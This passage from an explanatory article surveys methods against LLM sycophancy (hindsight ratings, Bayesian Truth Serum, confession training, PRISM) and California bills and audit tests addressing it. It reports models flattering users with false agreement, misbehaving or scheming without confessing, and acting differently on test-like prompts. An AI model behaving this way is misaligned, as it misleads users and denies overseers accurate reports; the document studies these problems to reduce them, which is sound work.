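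In tests of this approach, models advised simulated customers on products, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings could make customers more satisfied while leaving them worse off, for instance when the model gave a false impression of what a product could do. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome served customers better, both in the simulations and in a study with real people. In these settings, customers soon learn whether the advice was accurate, because a customer who needed a feature finds out whether the product has it.

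On the flu question, having users rate answers later could remove the conflict between accuracy and approval. Suppose users who have seen the outcome give the agreeing answer 0.2 instead of 0.9, while the tactful correction gets 0.7. The tactful correction then scores higher on both accuracy and approval, so no value of w favours false agreement.

Real outcomes can also mislead. Most people recover from flu without treatment, so a user who took antibiotics and felt better a few days later may credit the pills and rate the answer that agreed they would help even more highly. To correct that impression, the evaluator would need to know what would have happened without the antibiotics. A simulator can supply this comparison only if it correctly represents antibiotics as ineffective against flu. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the model simulates the outcomes itself,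 because the answer can no longer influence the evaluator's forecast. This protects against persuasive advice, but not against a misconception that the model shares with the user.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces human ratings and answer keys with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. In such a survey, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. The paper treats 64 answers from the same model to one prompt as the respondents.

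Suppose the user claims that antibiotics treat flu. Sixteen of the 64 answers say that they don't, but every answer predicted that only one in eight would say so. The main part of the score is

log(actual share of that answer / predicted share)

This part of the score is log(0.25/0.125), or about +0.69, for answers that correct the user, and log(0.75/0.875), or about −0.15, for answers that agree. A majority vote would have rewarded the agreeing answers. The other part of the score rewards accurate predictions and is the same for every answer in this example.

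Mytsyk and colleagues treat sycophancy as the probability that a model repeats the user's view instead of reporting its own belief. They prove that, in very large groups with suitable predictions, sycophantic answers earn less reward on average than honest ones, but they don't prove that training therefore reduces sycophancy. The reward also can't distinguish a model that always reports its belief from one that always reports the opposite, so the method relies on starting with a mostly honest model.

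The method was tested on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using 800 true-or-false questions for training and another 100 for testing. After training, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated one rose from 80% to 93%. The next table compares the method with four others that do use correct answers. Synthetic-data training uses examples in which the user's opinion doesn't affect the right answer. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the parts of the network that contribute most to sycophancy, and SMART trains on reasoning paths found by a search.

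| Method | Uses correct answers | Answers that changed, after training | Change in accuracy under pressure | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | +13 points | 9.4 |
| Reward for correctness | Yes | 5% | +17 points | 6.9 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | 1% | +22 points | 0.1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | 3% | +19 points | 0.1 |
| SMART | Yes | 17% | 0 | at least 1.1 |

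The Bayesian Truth Serum used no correct answers and did about as well as most of the alternatives, but it needed about 80 times as much computing as synthetic data. A developer who has an answer key would do better to use it. The results were weaker on other models. With the ordinary prompt, three of the four others changed their answers slightly more often after training. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but the researchers had to choose its saved version by hand because the automatic rule had picked one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. In five-turn conversations, all five models held their position longer, three of them significantly so.

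It is also unclear why the method works. When the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer, sycophancy fell nearly as much. When they removed that reward and kept the one for surprisingly common answers, the model collapsed onto a single answer. They ran each experiment only once.

The method replaces both the accuracy and approval signals with a measure of what the model believes. This removes the incentive to please the user, but Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that it would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. It also doesn't help with tone, where a user's approval is often the best evidence.

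### Rewarding honesty in a separate report

A developer can also keep the signals apart by applying them to different pieces of text. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model gives its main answer, the system asks for a confession that reports whether the answer followed the instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting that it cheated or guessed.

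The method relies on honesty being easier than a cover-up. If a model has just told the flu user that antibiotics will work, inventing a consistent defence takes more effort than admitting the claim was false, and the judge might detect the lie. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke false claims, broken instructions, cheating and scheming. According to OpenAI, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest.

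No user rates the confession, so the model can't trade honesty for approval there. But the reward for the main answer is unchanged, so the model may flatter users in that answer as often as before. The benefit depends on how the developer uses the confession, such as by showing it to the user, withholding answers that come with a serious admission, or counting admissions to find out which prompts lead to false agreement. If the developer lowered the main answer's reward after an admission, the model would have a reason to stop confessing.

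A confession can reveal only faults that the model can detect. If the model has the same misconception about antibiotics as the user, its confession will not include that error.

### Separate policies, combined later

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, from July 2026, describes PRISM, a method that trains a separate policy for each reward. The policies share one network, and a short learned prefix tells it which of them to act as. PRISM also trains one negative policy, which imitates answers that do badly on any of the rewards. As the model writes, the system combines the policies' scores for each possible next token:

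combined score = α₁ × (score from policy 1) + α₂ × (score from policy 2) + … − γ × (score from the negative policy)

A developer can change the weights α without retraining the model. They could give approval a low weight relative to accuracy for medical questions and a higher one for a letter of condolence.

In the ideal solution, however, combining separate policies in this way is equivalent to adding the rewards. Suppose the two policies have probabilities proportional to base(y) × exp(βr₁(y)) and base(y) × exp(βr₂(y)). If the weights α₁ and α₂ sum to 1 and γ is 0, raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives a policy proportional to base(y) × exp(β(α₁r₁(y) + α₂r₂(y))). With weights of 0.2 on the accuracy policy and 0.8 on the approval policy, the flu model would falsely agree 36% of the time, as it did when trained on the sum. Any improvement in the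 trade-off must come from the negative policy, which works like a soft version of a gate, or from easier training.

The experiments suggest that training becomes easier. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with PRISM scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative. Most of that gain came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, PRISM put 81% of answers in the required format, while the alternatives managed at most 28%. The share of correct answers was 33.0%, compared with 30.8% for the best alternative. On a larger model, PRISM's lead in overall score shrank to 0.6 points. In a test of helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored slightly higher on both. On one dataset, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for safety, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for a plain sum.

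The weights also worked as intended in a tool-use test with rewards for correctness, format and length, where raising the weight on any one reward gave the best result on that measure. None of the experiments used accuracy and user approval as the rewards. Each extra policy increases the memory and computing needed for each answer.

PRISM therefore moves the choice of weights from training to use, which makes a bad choice easier to correct but also easier to make. A company could raise the weight on approval overnight if usage fell, or offer it as a setting, which would appeal most to users who want to hear that they are right.

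### Legal limits on validation

Developers can reverse any of these choices, so some lawmakers have tried to set legal limits. California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots for children, came closest to regulating the trade-off between accuracy and approval. Companion chatbots can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and they can include general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours. According to a California Legislature analysis, one of these was "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy" or over the child's safety. The state's Attorney General and individuals could have sought penalties, according to *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids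 Act)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

Industry groups opposed the bill. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills* reports that Aodhan Downey of CCIA, a technology trade association, called such standards "subjective" and said they could expose companies to a wave of lawsuits. The objection is somewhat persuasive when a child asks about friendship or faith, but much less so when the child has a false belief about medicine.

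Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products. CalMatters' *AB 1064* records that the legislature dropped its consideration of the veto in January 2026. Newsom was objecting to the whole bill, but his argument applies well to the clause on accuracy. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so on a strict reading any chatbot is foreseeably capable of endorsing a false belief. A rule that limited how often a chatbot endorsed false beliefs would be easier to meet.

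California's next bills dropped the comparison with accuracy. *SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that would require companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. The bill calls a response "sycophantic" if it validates what a user wants or prefers and its main purpose or effect is to boost engagement. It is excessively so if it is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. A parallel bill, AB 2023, also covers "excessively sycophantic" responses, according to another California Legislature analysis.

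SB 1119's definition contains neither "beliefs" nor "factual accuracy". A chatbot that told a child that antibiotics cure flu might fall outside it if the error had nothing to do with engagement. The definition could, however, cover a chatbot that flattered a child about a sound plan in order to prolong the conversation. The committee also mentions a New York chatbot bill, S9051, that passed in 2026 and builds on AB 1064's language, but that doesn't mean it kept the accuracy clause.

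SB 1119 would add annual independent audits and civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million, enough to influence how it weights accuracy and approval in the reward.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter with demands that concern the reward more directly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they asked companies to train the people who provide human feedback in policies on sycophantic outputs, and to keep decisions about model safety separate from revenue. They also asked companies to publish the specific changes they made to training data and fine-tuning after finding such outputs. The letter is not binding, but publishing those changes would let outsiders see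 how a company had responded, which OpenAI's summaries after the GPT-4o update did not.

Free-speech law may limit what a statute can require. The committee's staff argue that the US Constitution does not protect the output of an AI system operating on its own, but courts have only begun to consider the question. A rule about factual accuracy could be especially vulnerable to legal challenge because the state would have to decide which claims are accurate.

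### How a regulator could test compliance

To enforce a rule like AB 1064's, a regulator would need to tell whether a chatbot gives a wrong answer to validate a user's belief or because it doesn't know the right one. The regulator could first ask factual questions in neutral terms and keep those the chatbot answers correctly. It would then ask them again in the voice of a child who holds a false belief, and count how often the chatbot abandons the correct answer. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these changes, since the chatbot has just answered the same questions correctly.

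The regulator should also include children whose beliefs are true in the test, so that a chatbot can't pass by contradicting everyone. The regulator would have to report accuracy as well as the number of changed answers, because two models in Mytsyk and colleagues' experiments very rarely changed their answers but gave the same answer almost regardless of the question.

A small test can't establish that a failure is rare. If a chatbot changes 4 answers out of 100, its true rate could be from about 2% to 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 questions with no failures. Single questions would also miss agreement that builds over a long conversation, so some tests should run for many turns, with a child who repeats the belief or becomes upset. Because models can learn to behave differently on prompts that look like tests, the prompts should resemble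 real conversations and reach the chatbot through the ordinary app.

An auditor with access to a company's reward model could look for the problem before it reached users by repeating Shapira and colleagues' audit and listing the prompts on which the reward favours the false belief. This is more informative than asking for the value of w, since the stated weight can differ greatly from the effective one. The auditor would need the complete reward, including any accuracy term and penalty, because these might cancel a tilt in the approval model.

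SB 1119's definition depends on whether validation serves engagement, so it requires different evidence. Internal documents could show whether that was the purpose. To show the effect, a company could train two versions of its chatbot that differ only in the weight on an engagement signal, as Meta did with hearts, and measure how often each validates children and how long children keep using it. An outside tester who sees only the finished chatbot can count validating answers but can't tell which part of the reward produced them.
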